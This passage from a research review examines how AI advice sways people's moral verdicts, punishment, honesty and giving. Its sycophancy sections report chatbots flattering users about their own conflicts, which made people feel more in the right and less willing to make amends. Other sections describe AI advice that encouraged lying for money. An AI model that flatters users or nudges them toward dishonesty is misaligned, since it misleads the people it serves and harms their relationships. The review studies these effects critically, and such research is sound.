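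By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that people conformed considerably more to an AI's answers to moral dilemmas when those answers came with a sentence or two of justification (d = 0.80). Participants in Moscow answered the dilemmas aloud after hearing a recording that they believed was an AI system. On most of the dilemmas, the recorded answers went against common moral norms. People who heard the justified answers conformed almost as much as people who heard six actors agree on the same answers. The justified answers were also longer, which might explain some of the effect; Landes and colleagues ruled out that explanation in their own experiment. But reasons may well matter more for strange advice, because an answer that sounds wrong and comes without a reason could be an error.

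### Does this show deference?

Landes and colleagues argue by elimination. If people had relied on their trust in the advisor, a bad record should have reduced the influence of its advice. If the reasons had convinced them, removing the reasons should have reduced it too. Neither happened, so they conclude that people check whether advice "seems good enough" and, if nothing is obviously wrong with it, adopt it because the AI recommended it. This fits people's rejection of the absurd advice, but it doesn't explain why they moved the other way instead of staying where they were.

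The conclusion is plausible, but the experiments don't rule out every other explanation. The "good" reasons may not have been very good. In the first experiment, people rated the quality of the selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and the altruistic advice at 79, and the third experiment used only selfish advice. If the reasons for selling online were weak, removing them would make little difference even to people who respond to reasons. The altruistic advice would have been a better test.

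People may also have known the reasons already: that $300 is more than $200 and, in the bridge dilemma, that five is more than one. Even the version without reasons ended by repeating that the laptop could sell for $300 online, which is the main reason to break the promise. A recommendation could then prompt people to reconsider that reason and give it more weight, which is closer to being convinced than to deferring. If so, these experiments show that *familiar* reasons add little to a recommendation. An advisor that told the owner something new, such as that the uncle had already found another laptop, might have much more influence.

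Participants' accounts of their own reasoning don't establish what influenced them. In the third experiment, those who read good reasons reported rethinking their answer more than those who read none, although their verdicts moved only slightly further. Participants mostly rejected the idea that the recommendation itself was a reason to change. They may not have known what influenced them, or they may have thought of the reasons themselves, as they claimed.

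A follow-up study could give some people the reasons without a recommendation. If their verdicts moved as far, that would suggest reasons alone can change verdicts. As with Lyu and colleagues' chatbots, a new dilemma without advice would also help show whether people had been convinced or had only deferred. People convinced that a family promise matters less than $100 should apply that view to a promised bicycle, whereas people who had only deferred would have no such view to apply.

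### Dilemmas in which advice had little effect

Advice doesn't always change verdicts, even on the trolley problem. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) repeated the trolley experiment in Japan and added a comparison group without advice. In that group, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Advice from ChatGPT or an expert changed verdicts on diverting the trolley but had no detectable effect on verdicts about pushing the stranger. Ikeda suggests that logical advice may not influence decisions based on negative emotions, such as horror at pushing someone to their death.

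That explanation doesn't fit the American results, where the bridge was the dilemma on which advice reversed the majority. The comparison group, which Ikeda thinks brought the limit to light, can't account for the disagreement either, because Krügel and colleagues found a large gap between people who had read opposite advice, and adding a comparison group wouldn't remove that gap. Ikeda's comparison group was also a separate sample of 111 people who answered several tasks together, so differences from it are harder to interpret.

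Culture isn't an obvious explanation either. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) had 130 adults in Japan judge both dilemmas and then read ChatGPT's arguments against their verdicts. 32% reversed their verdict on the switch dilemma and 37% on the bridge dilemma. The study had no control group, and some participants would have changed their verdicts anyway. But Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found that only 14% of verdicts crossed the midpoint over about a week without advice, so the counterarguments probably caused many of these reversals. Perhaps emotion protects a verdict from a general recommendation but not from an argument against that specific verdict, though nobody has compared the two in the same experiment.

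Ikeda's findings do agree with those of Tamura and colleagues on who changes their mind. In Ikeda's experiment, it was people who generally find decisions hard and worry about getting them wrong. In the experiment by Tamura and colleagues, it was people who had been less confident in their first verdict or had found it more difficult. Trust in AI did not predict who changed their mind in either experiment. This supports the idea that people take advice to escape from a hard choice, but unsure people should also be easier to convince with reasons.

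Wolff found a different limit. In the dissertation's first study, people read each dilemma and short, reasoned advice on it before choosing. For a typical dilemma, the statistical model implies that 42% of people without advice chose the deontological option. With advice from an AI system, this rose to 56% when the advice was deontological and stayed at 42% when it was utilitarian. Human advice produced almost the same pattern. Wolff concludes that people readily accept advice that agrees with common moral norms and resist advice that goes against them.

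But a simpler explanation also fits the figures, and a similar one could explain why strictness seemed to work better than leniency in the Hong Kong study. Suppose that reading any reasoned advice makes people more careful about moral rules and adds 7 points, while the recommendation itself moves people 7 points in its own direction. Deontological advice then gives 42 + 7 + 7 = 56%, and utilitarian advice gives 42 + 7 − 7 = 42%. The two kinds of advice would be equally influential, even though the utilitarian advice appears to have no effect. Wolff could have checked this by including a group that read a balanced discussion with no recommendation.

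Two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis also involved choices with no moral content, such as whether to take a train or a bus, so it is unclear what "deontological" advice about them means. The limit, if real, doesn't apply to every kind of dilemma or conversation. In Wolff's second study, both selfish and altruistic advice changed verdicts on everyday dilemmas, and the longer dialogues that Lyu and colleagues tested raised people's utilitarian inclination.

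### Reversing a verdict with contrary advice

None of these experiments on short advice measured how long a changed verdict lasts. Landes and colleagues suspect it may not last long, because people who defer have no reasons of their own for the verdict. A related field study of military cadets tested whether people keep a changed verdict when the same advisor recommends the opposite.

In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 American cadets worked for three months with either a human or a robot assistant in command exercises. They then had to choose among five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million. After the cadets' first choice, the assistant advised them in writing to minimise total deaths, and they chose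 again. The assistant then advised them to minimise civilian deaths, and they chose a third time.

The first recommendation changed the choices of 30 cadets (48%), with almost identical rates for the robot and the human. After the second recommendation, 28 of those 30 changed again, and 16 ended with their original choice. Tossell and colleagues call this a "moral rebound", in which people return to their own values after going along with an advisor. They count the other 14 as having made a lasting change.

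The first recommendation had almost no lasting effect on the cadets' choices. Only one of the 62 cadets finished more willing to sacrifice civilians than at the start, so at least 13 of those 14 must have become more protective of civilians. Cadets who were simply returning to their own values would have stopped once they reached them, but 19 went further, so at least some of them were probably following the latest advice.

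Their explanations changed along with their choices. Among cadets with the robot, the share who justified their choice by the total number of deaths fell from 49% to 22% after the second recommendation, while the share who appealed to the protection of civilians rose from 34% to 59%. Hardly any said they were just doing what the assistant told them. The second recommendation may have convinced them, reminded them of what they already believed, or given them a respectable reason to comply. Tossell and colleagues had no group that chose a third time without a second recommendation, so they could not tell whether the cadets were returning to their own values or obeying the latest advice.

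## Flattering chatbots and judgments of one's own conduct

In the experiments so far, participants judged invented people or imaginary dilemmas. People who tell a chatbot about a quarrel usually want to know whether they themselves behaved badly. They hope to hear that they didn't, and chatbots often tell them that. *Sycophancy* is an AI system's tendency to affirm the user more than is warranted.

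In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 people and concluded that flattery from a chatbot makes people more certain that they were right and less willing to make amends. These experiments are the closest thing to evidence on blame, but they compared a flattering chatbot with a critical one, so they can't show what flattery does by itself.

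### How often language models side with the user

Cheng and colleagues first tested 11 language models on three kinds of text. They used 3,027 requests for personal advice, 6,560 statements about questionable acts (such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto some work), and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For the advice and the statements, they calculated

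endorsement rate = responses that endorse the action / (responses that endorse it + responses that disapprove of it)

Human replies to the requests for advice had an endorsement rate of 39%. The tables in an earlier version with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), imply an average of about 87% for the models, more than twice the human rate. In the final abstract, Cheng and colleagues write that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", but this must be a gap in percentage points.

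The rate leaves out responses that took no clear position, which were the majority for people and for every model. Across all responses, people explicitly endorsed the action 12% of the time, compared with 19% for GPT-4o and 39% for GPT-5. Two of the 11 models endorsed actions less often than people did. Most models therefore take the user's side more than people do, but the size of the difference depends heavily on whether the rate includes responses that took no clear position.

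On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user 51% of the time. One user had left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree because a park had no bins. The top commenter said the user was in the wrong, while GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable". Cheng and colleagues had picked only posts whose top reply went against the user, so the human rate of siding with users was 0% by design. A second group of people would surely have acquitted some of them. Cheng and colleagues report that their conclusion holds when they use verdicts from paid online raters instead. It would help to know how often the models condemned users whom Reddit had acquitted, because a model that errs equally in both directions is unreliable but not flattering.

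These models date from 2024 and 2025, but flattery has not obviously gone away. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (November 2026) reports that an assistant with no instructions to flatter agreed with users' views 72–80% of the time, though some of that agreement may have been deserved.

### Imagined and real conflicts

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person in a Reddit story. In one story, a man tells his parents at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant. His brother's wife had miscarried three weeks earlier. His siblings become suspicious, so he tells them too and asks them to keep quiet, but his brother tells his own wife, who cries for the rest of Christmas. Participants read a reply telling the man that he was or wasn't in the wrong. They then rated, from his point of view, how much he was in the right and how willing he would be to make amends.

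The third experiment used participants' own conflicts. Cheng and colleagues looked for people who remembered an experience very similar to one of four situations, such as not inviting a sibling to a small party or visiting an ex's art show without telling a partner. They chose ambiguous, fairly minor situations so that opinions could change and nobody would come to harm. The 800 participants each exchanged eight messages with a version of GPT-4o. Half of them talked to a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other half to one instructed to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Both chatbots were also instructed to be polite and empathic.

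Afterwards, participants rated on a 7-point scale how far they were in the right. They also rated three statements about *repair intention*, the willingness to apologise, put things right or change one's behaviour after a conflict. The table shows how much higher or lower ratings were with flattering replies than with critical ones. The Cohen's d values are estimates based on standard deviations calculated from the reported confidence intervals.

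| Experiment | People | In the right | Repair intention | d, in the right | d, repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | 1.26 | −0.84 |
| Imagined conflict, "human" or "AI" author | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | 0.91 | −0.63 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | 0.63 | −0.26 |

The preprint by Cheng and colleagues covered only the first and last of these experiments, with 1,604 people, and the main results of both are the same in the final version. The added experiment tested whether it matters who people think wrote the reply. Participants trusted the reply more when they believed a person had written it, but Cheng and colleagues, like Wolff, found no sign that the supposed author changed its effect on participants' judgments.

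The live chats about real conflicts are better evidence because participants were judging something they had done. People who imagine being the man at Christmas may be guessing how they would feel after such a reply. But participants in the live chats gave their ratings immediately afterwards, and Cheng and colleagues then told them that the chatbot's opinion had been assigned for the experiment, so it is unknown how long the 1.03-point difference would have lasted.

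### Feeling right and making amends

In all three experiments, flattery affected repair intention less than it affected people's belief that they were right. In the live chat, participants' average rating of how right they were was about 4.1 with the critical chatbot and 5.1 with the flattering one. Average repair intention was about 4.7 with the critical chatbot and 4.2 with the flattering one, which is still slightly above the midpoint.

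The two effects in the live chat differ by 0.37 standard deviations. The groups are large enough, unlike those in the Hong Kong experiment, for this difference to be significant whatever the correlation between the two ratings. Measurement noise is also unlikely to explain the difference, because repair intention averages three answers and should be less noisy than the single rating of being in the right.

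This apparent dissociation is between a moral judgment and a plan to do something, because repair intention isn't a component of moral judgment. People have reasons to apologise besides guilt, such as wanting to end an argument, keep a friend or comfort someone who is upset. Those reasons remain even if a chatbot persuades them they did nothing wrong.

Some of the results in the preprint support this explanation. More agreeable people were more willing to make amends, but they were no more likely to think they had been in the wrong. People who had left someone out rated themselves 0.52 points less in the right and 0.67 points more willing to make amends than people who had interfered in someone else's business. Willingness to make amends can therefore change at least as much as the belief that one was right. People who have left someone out may want to make amends partly because they can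 see that the other person is hurt.

Another possible explanation is that both chatbots had instructions to take a position on whether the user had been in the wrong, but not to suggest any action, such as an apology, unless the user asked about it. Repair intention might have changed more if the chatbots had argued about apologies. The Hong Kong experiment has the same weakness. The real conflicts were also in the past, and some participants had presumably apologised already or lost touch with the other person, so they had less reason to change their answers. That could explain why, measured in standard deviations, repair intention changed about two-thirds as much as rightness in the imagined conflicts but only about 40% as much in the real ones.

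### Being wrong and being at fault

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment that used the same questions as Cheng's earlier study, and it gives their exact wording. Participants answered the question "is your behavior in this situation in the right or in the wrong?" Taken literally, this is a question about whether one's own act was wrong. But in a quarrel, the person "in the wrong" is usually the one at fault, so many participants may have treated it as a question about blame.

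In the Christmas story, the man might decide that it was wrong to tell his siblings, but that he is hardly to blame for his sister-in-law's tears because he had asked them to keep quiet. Or he might think he had every right to share the news, but blame himself for not foreseeing how it would hurt her. A single rating can't express either view. To measure self-blame, researchers would have to ask people how much they are to blame for what happened, and ideally whether they meant it and could have prevented it.

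One of the statements about repair, "I should apologize for what happened", comes closer to measuring blame, because it is about the person and the outcome. But people also apologise for things they don't think were their fault. The statement about changing oneself comes from research on shame, and someone could reject it while accepting all the blame for a single lapse.

The best evidence on self-blame may be the messages that participants in the imagined conflicts wrote to the other person before rating anything. Cheng and colleagues found an apology or an admission of fault in 75% of messages written after critical replies and 50% of those written after flattering ones. However, they counted apologies and admissions together. The instructions also asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, just after they had read a reply that began with a verdict, so some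 may have repeated that verdict.

### A flatterer compared with a critic

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the comparison model in the imagined conflicts as critical but polite. The one in the live chat was no more neutral, and its criticism could account for some or all of the effect. If participants would have rated themselves at 5.1 before the conversation, flattery changed nothing and criticism lowered their ratings by a full point. If they would have started at 4.1, flattery accounted for the whole difference. Cheng and colleagues didn't ask for a rating beforehand and had no group that talked about something else, so their results fit either possibility or any mix of the two. The results support the claim that critical AI increases prosocial intentions as well as they support the paper's own title.

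The researchers acknowledge that they had no neutral comparison and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. If so, flattery may have little effect beyond that of a neutral conversation, and criticism would explain more of the gap between the flattering and critical chatbots. The comparison is still useful in practice. GPT-4o and GPT-5, given the same conversations to continue without special instructions, both endorsed users' actions about as often as the flattering chatbot did. This suggests that the flattering chatbot is close to what people normally get, so the experiment shows what they might think if their chatbot disagreed with them.

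Criticism may also work by drawing attention to the other person. The critical chatbot mentioned the other person's perspective far more often than the flattering one, which did so in fewer than 10% of its messages. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this difference is why flattery reduces repair intention, but they didn't vary it separately from approval. An experiment could compare the flattering chatbot with one that tells users they were right but also asks how the other person felt. This would show whether approval or the missing perspective matters more.

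Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, built a neutral chatbot by having a language model remove approving language from ordinary responses. In a three-week study with 1,364 people, they compared it with a flattering chatbot and a challenging one. People who talked with the flattering chatbot felt more certain of their views than people who talked with the challenging one, but not detectably more certain than people who talked with the neutral one. This is what one would expect if much of the difference between the flattering and challenging groups came from the challenges.

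But flattery probably has some effect too. In another of their experiments, 391 people had a single conversation with a chatbot about a personal situation, and those with the flattering chatbot rated it higher for providing confidence and clarity than those with the neutral one (d = 0.39). These results concern certainty rather than who was right in a quarrel, so the effect of flattery alone on self-judgment is still unknown.

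### Why people preferred the flattering chatbot

In the live chat, people rated the flattering chatbot's responses 0.46 points higher in quality than the critical one's. They also had more trust in its competence (by 0.43 points) and moral integrity (by 0.45 points), and were more willing to use it again (by 0.61 points). Some participants called the flattering chatbot "objective" or "fair". About 7% of comments on it mentioned objectivity, similar to the 8% for the critical one, so people didn't see the flattery as obvious bias.

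Some of this preference could come from disliking a critic. But Ibrahim and colleagues also had 500 people try the flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the flattering one, compared with the 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. People therefore like flattery even when they have a neutral alternative, which is a problem if developers train chatbots on users' approval.

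People who approve of a chatbot aren't always responding to flattery, though. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (*Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, 2026) criticise common measures of sycophancy for penalising *conversational receptiveness*, showing that one has considered another person's view, even while disagreeing. They had a language model rewrite Reddit replies to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 98% of cases, but the rewritten replies scored as more sycophantic.

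This criticism applies to measures that count validation, positive language or indirectness. It doesn't undermine the endorsement rate, which counts approval of the action itself, and both chatbots in the live chat had instructions to be respectful. Isley and colleagues also found that 200 people rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a 7-point scale, although these versions still told the user they were in the wrong. For replies that language models originally wrote, the gain was only 0.13 points. The raters were onlookers, so it is not yet known whether people like receptive criticism as much when it is about them.

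#### Warning labels

The warning-label experiment tested whether warning people about flattery reduces its effects. In it, 2,610 people discussed a real conflict with a flattering chatbot, and some saw a banner warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong. One version added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both warnings reduced trust in the chatbot's morality (d = −0.18 and −0.16) and how objective it seemed (d = −0.11 for both). The effects on people's belief that they were right were not significant (d = −0.08 and −0.09), and their intention to repair the relationship hardly changed.

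Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that warnings change what people think of the chatbot without reducing its influence. But the effects on perceived objectivity and on the belief that one was right are nearly the same size, so this conclusion makes the mistake Gelman and Stern described. The warnings may have reduced both slightly. Going by the confidence intervals, they are unlikely to have lowered people's belief that they were right by more than 0.20 standard deviations, which is less than a third of the difference between the flattering and critical chatbots.

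### Blaming the other person

If a chatbot persuades people that they were right, they might blame the other person more. The Star's *Seeking a sounding board beware the eager to please chatbot* (2026) describes a participant in the live chat who had argued with his partner about talking to his ex-girlfriend. He first admitted that he might be playing down his partner's feelings. After a few messages with the chatbot, he decided that his partner was in the wrong.

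The only direct test of this so far found no such effect on average. In their three-week study, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues had found that people who used the flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people who used the neutral one (d = 0.20). To test whether flattery had given people a worse opinion of those they had quarrelled with, they ran a further preregistered experiment with 1,099 people, reported in a footnote. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who used the flattering chatbot did not blame the other person more than people who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective.

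With two equal groups, an experiment of that size would usually detect an effect of about d = 0.17, so a large effect on blame is unlikely. But the 0.63 for self-judgment comes from a comparison with a critical chatbot, and the experiment on blaming others used a neutral one, so the two results don't show that flattery changes self-judgment more than blame of others. To test that, researchers would have to ask the same people how much they blame themselves and how much they blame the other person.

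Flattery could well affect self-blame and blame of the other person differently, because blaming one person less in a quarrel doesn't require blaming the other more. In the Christmas story, the flattering reply told the man that he wasn't in the wrong, but also that it was normal for his sister-in-law to be upset. Someone who accepts both points has no reason to blame either of them, and the path model allows for that.

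Chatbots can also improve people's attitudes to someone they disagree with. *Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 Americans in total. A chatbot that argued against people's political views but also acknowledged those views and asked questions left them feeling warmer towards their opponents than a blunter one did. In *SpeakSoftly* (2026), a study of AI prompts during couples' arguments, many participants reported that the prompts helped them see their partner's side. Warmth and perspective-taking may reduce blame, but a person can feel warmly towards a partner and still blame them for the argument.

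No published experiment seems to have had a chatbot argue that a third person deserves more or less blame and then measured blame separately from wrongness. Researchers could easily run one using the case of the manager who promoted a relative. Participants could rate how wrong the promotion was and how much blame the manager deserves, both before and after a chatbot mentions the owner's threat, to check whether blame falls more than wrongness.

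## AI influence on punishment, honesty and giving

The punishment ratings in the Hong Kong study had no consequences for participants or wrongdoers. Experiments on lying, donating and signing petitions give little support to the idea that AI influences people's actions less than their ratings, which might be expected because people may take more care when a decision costs them money or hurts somebody. The evidence on punishment is much more limited. In one experiment people punished with real money, but it tested whether following AI advice excuses a wrongdoer, rather than whether AI influences the people punishing.

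### Paying to punish someone who took advice

*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025) reports a three-stage experiment. First, 51 people and the language model GPT-4 wrote advice about a choice between two options. Option A gave the decision-maker 100 points and a carbon-offset charity none, while option B gave the decision-maker 60 points and the charity 40. Sixty decision-makers then chose an option after receiving advice to be selfish, advice to be generous or no advice. Finally, 633 American evaluators learned what a decision-maker had chosen, which option any advice had favoured, and whether a person or an AI had written it.

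Each evaluator had 70 points and could spend up to 20 of them on punishment. Each point they spent took three points from the decision-maker. A hundred points were worth £4, and evaluators knew that some of their decisions, chosen at random, would be carried out.

In the case that evaluators judged, an AI advised the decision-makers. The evaluators received no advice themselves and never read the AI's advice, so the experiment can't show whether an AI could persuade people to choose a harsher or milder penalty.

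When a decision-maker chose selfishly without advice, evaluators spent 5.41 points on average to punish them, which cost the decision-maker about 65p. The table shows how evaluators responded when the selfish decision-maker had received advice. Responsibility runs from 0 (all on the decision-maker) to 100 (all on the advisor).

| Advice received | Advisor | Points spent on punishment | Advisor's responsibility |
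|---|---|---|---|
| Be selfish | Human | 4.35 | 37.8 |
| Be selfish | AI | 4.33 | 35.7 |
| Be generous | Human | 6.21 | 15.9 |
| Be generous | AI | 6.03 | 16.6 |

Averaged over the two advisors, advice to be selfish lowered punishment by 1.07 points and advice to be generous raised it by 0.71. Both effects are small (d = 0.18 and 0.12), since the standard deviation was about 6 points. The path model would predict both, because a person who was urged to be selfish has a partial excuse, and a person who ignored advice to be generous has less of one. But evaluators also spent about half a point more on punishing generous decision-makers who had ignored advice than those who had followed it. Ignoring advice to be selfish isn't a fault, so some of the effect may be a dislike of people who ignore advice.

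Whether the advisor was human or AI made no detectable difference to punishment, but evaluators held people slightly more responsible when they had followed selfish advice from an AI than when the same advice came from a human (p = 0.036). Leib and colleagues call this a gap between perception and behaviour. One explanation they suggest is that evaluators weren't willing to pay for the extra punishment they thought people advised by AI deserved.

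That would be an interesting dissociation, since responsibility is close to blame. But the difference in responsibility was only 2 points out of 100 (d = 0.08), and a difference that small should hardly affect punishment anyway. When the human advisor's message changed from generous to selfish, responsibility shifted by 21.9 points and punishment fell by 1.86. At the same rate, a 2-point difference in responsibility would change punishment by

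1.86 × (2.05 / 21.9) ≈ 0.17 points

The 95% confidence interval for the difference in punishment between the two advisors runs from −0.34 to 0.30, so it includes both 0.17 and zero. Evaluators may therefore have punished exactly in line with how responsible they thought people were. The results do show that the direction of the advice mattered far more than its source.

Differences between the questions could also produce a gap between responsibility and punishment. The responsibility question made evaluators divide a fixed amount between the decision-maker and the advisor, while the punishment question concerned only the decision-maker. Every evaluator also judged all ten combinations of advice and choice, so some may have noticed that only the advisor had changed and set the same penalty to be consistent.

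### Advising the people who set the penalty

There is little evidence on whether AI advice changes the penalty someone sets. None of the studies below combines a conversation with an AI, a comparison group without advice, and a penalty that the person setting it has to pay for.

In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials*, Watamura, Liu and Ioku (2025) had Japanese adults act as jurors in a murder case. In the first experiment, a woman had strangled her sleeping husband, either after regular domestic violence or because she was fed up with his chronic illness. In the second, a man had killed his mother, who either had terminal cancer and wanted to die or was pressing him to move out. Participants read that an experienced judge recommended prison and an AI recommended a suspended sentence, or the reverse. They then gave their own decision on a scale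 from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). The recommendation was labeled as an AI's, but no working AI system produced it.

Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed data from the 1,647 people who passed the attention checks. Mitigating facts lowered the sentence by 1.76 points in the first experiment and 2.37 in the second. Swapping the judge's and the AI's recommendations changed the sentence by 0.04 and 0.24 points, respectively, neither significantly. Xie could rule out an effect as large as d = 0.2 only in the first experiment. In the second, sentences shifted slightly towards the AI's recommendation.

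Watamura and colleagues take this to mean that jurors may give an AI's opinion as much weight as a judge's. But the two recommendations always pointed in opposite directions, so if each had moved people by two points, the effects would have cancelled out and the averages would look the same as if everyone had ignored both. Comparing a group that heard only from the AI with a group that heard from nobody would have shown whether the AI's opinion had any effect.

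Watamura and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hayashi and colleagues in which mock jurors in a robbery and murder case deferred to sentencing requests from both an AI and human experts. However, the jurors gave the human experts more weight when a heavier sentence was at stake.

A computer system can also influence a sentence without recommending one. In *Investigating the Influence of Legal Case Retrieval Systems on Users' Decision Process* (2023), law students chose harsher sentences when a case search system showed them precedents with harsher sentences. Precedents with lighter sentences had no significant effect. This resembles the lopsided result in Hong Kong, but the law students had little experience of sentencing.

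Judges have changed penalties in real cases after advice from software. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes an analysis of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, where a program scored offenders' risk of reoffending and recommended alternatives such as probation for those at low risk. The recommendations raised low-risk offenders' likelihood of avoiding jail by 16% for drug crimes, 11% for fraud and 6% for larceny. Offenders with such a recommendation received jail terms that were nearly a month shorter on average.

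A risk score is relevant to the purpose of a penalty, so it should change punishment but not judgments of wrongness or blame. The Virginia results fit that prediction, but confirming it would require data on how wrong the judges thought the crimes were. The program also didn't argue with the judges, so the results provide little evidence about how conversation with an AI affects moral judgment.

How often judges agree with a risk tool is a poor measure of its influence, because some would have made the same decision without it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one experiment followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Several other studies in the review found that judges often overrode the recommendations. In sentencing, whether they did so depended partly on the offender's age, marital status and employment.

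#### Views on the death penalty

*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues* (Williams-Ceci and colleagues, 2026) measured views on the death penalty. Dolan (2026) describes the experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write a short essay on the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 suggested ways to complete their sentences that favored one side. A participant writing about the death penalty might see a suggestion that it should not be legal, according to Scientific American.

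Participants' opinions moved towards the AI's side, while the control group's did not. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no detectable difference. In an earlier experiment on standardised testing, opinions shifted by nearly half a point on a 5-point scale compared with a control group. The shift appeared even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the AI's suggestions, and it was larger than the effect of reading the same arguments as a list.

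Neither account gives a separate result for the death penalty. If people were split equally among the four topics, only about 270 wrote about it, and they were divided again among conditions. It is reasonable to expect that views on the death penalty moved like the others, but the size of the change is unknown. Like the death penalty question in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, this question was about a policy, not what a particular offender deserves.

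The game that Leib, Köbis and Soraperra used would directly test whether an AI can change how much people punish. Before evaluators spend their points, an AI could argue for leniency with some, argue for severity with others, and discuss the case with a third group without taking a side. If evaluators also rated how wrong the selfish choice was, researchers could compare the change in those ratings with the change in points spent on punishment.

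### Lying for money

Honesty is easier to study, because researchers can give people a reason to lie and see whether they do. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?*, Leib, Köbis and colleagues (2023) asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the number. Each point they reported was worth 50p, and one participant in ten received the money. Nobody could check an individual's report, but honest reports should average 3.5.

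Participants first read advice to be honest, advice to report a high number, or no advice. Some advice came from other people, who could earn a bonus if it worked. The rest came from GPT-J, a small open language model from before ChatGPT, which the researchers had trained on the human advice. People without advice reported 3.98 on average. Those advised to report a high number averaged 4.59 when the advice came from the AI and 4.58 when it came from a person. The AI's advice more than doubled the average exaggeration, from 0.48 to 1.09 points above the honest average of 3.5 (d ≈ 0.4).

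These participants knew only that the advice could have come from either source, and they guessed which one no better than chance. Other participants were told that an AI had written the advice but still reported 4.61, so disclosure gave no protection, even with a model far weaker than current ones.

Advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Leib and colleagues suggest that people want to lie for profit and welcome a justification. This may be right, but advice to be honest also could not have lowered the average as much as advice to lie could have raised it. The largest possible fall was 0.48 points, and the experiment could easily have missed a fall of half that size.

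Participants also rated over-reporting on scales from 0 to 100. Among those who knew the source of the advice, people who had read advice to lie rated over-reporting as more justifiable than people who had read advice to be honest (41 against 28) and as more appropriate (34 against 26). These differences are about 0.4 and 0.3 standard deviations, and the same groups' die reports differed by about 0.4 standard deviations. So the advice changed what people did about as much as what they said was acceptable. However, people gave these ratings after reporting their number, and some may have called lying justifiable because they had just lied.

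AI can also make people less honest without advising them or persuading them that lying is acceptable. Leib, Köbis and Soraperra describe later work by Köbis and colleagues (2024), in which people cheated more when they delegated a profitable report to an AI system than when they made it themselves. They cheated more often when they instructed the system by setting a goal or choosing its training data than when they had to write explicit rules, probably because someone can ask for "more profit" without spelling out the lie.

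### Giving money away

In the die game, people who followed the advice to lie could also earn more money. Donation experiments test whether AI can persuade people to give money away. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 2,888 people had a text conversation and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children.

Some participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Others talked with one of 18 professional fundraisers from a firm that had raised money for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The rest chatted about an unrelated topic. Participants didn't know whether a person or an AI was trying to persuade them.

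Compared with the unrelated chat, the fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6p and the AI raised it by 21.3p. The control group didn't discuss the charity, so some of each increase could come from spending ten minutes thinking about children in need. That can't explain the 14.7p gap between the AI and the fundraisers. The share of people who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI, and those who donated also gave more.

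About four and a half months later, the participants who returned received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on this second donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also followed up their experiments on political opinions, where the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points out of 100 to 1.9 after five to ten months. If the effect on donations had faded at the same rate, about 3p of the 21.3p would have remained. The margin of error was nearly 5p even in the original experiment, so the smaller follow-up would probably have missed a 3p effect. The results don't show that the effect on giving fades faster than the effect on opinions.

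### Does a cost protect people from influence?

The best comparison comes from experiments that measured opinions and actions after the same conversations. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had 14,779 British adults talk with an AI about either a neutral topic or one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign a petition, people had to go to another website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive messages from the organisation behind it.

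In the second of two studies, the conversation about the petition raised the signing rate by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standard deviations. The standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed 50 percentage points, so the increase in signing was at least 0.39 standard deviations, more than twice the increase in support.

The AI affected signing mostly among people who already supported the petition, and opinions mostly among those who didn't. An AI could similarly change moral conduct without changing judgment, for example by prompting someone to donate who already believes donating is good but hasn't got round to it. Making amends after a quarrel is different, because people find it hard to apologize when they feel entirely in the right. In the flattery experiments, people's intention to make amends changed less than their belief that they were right.

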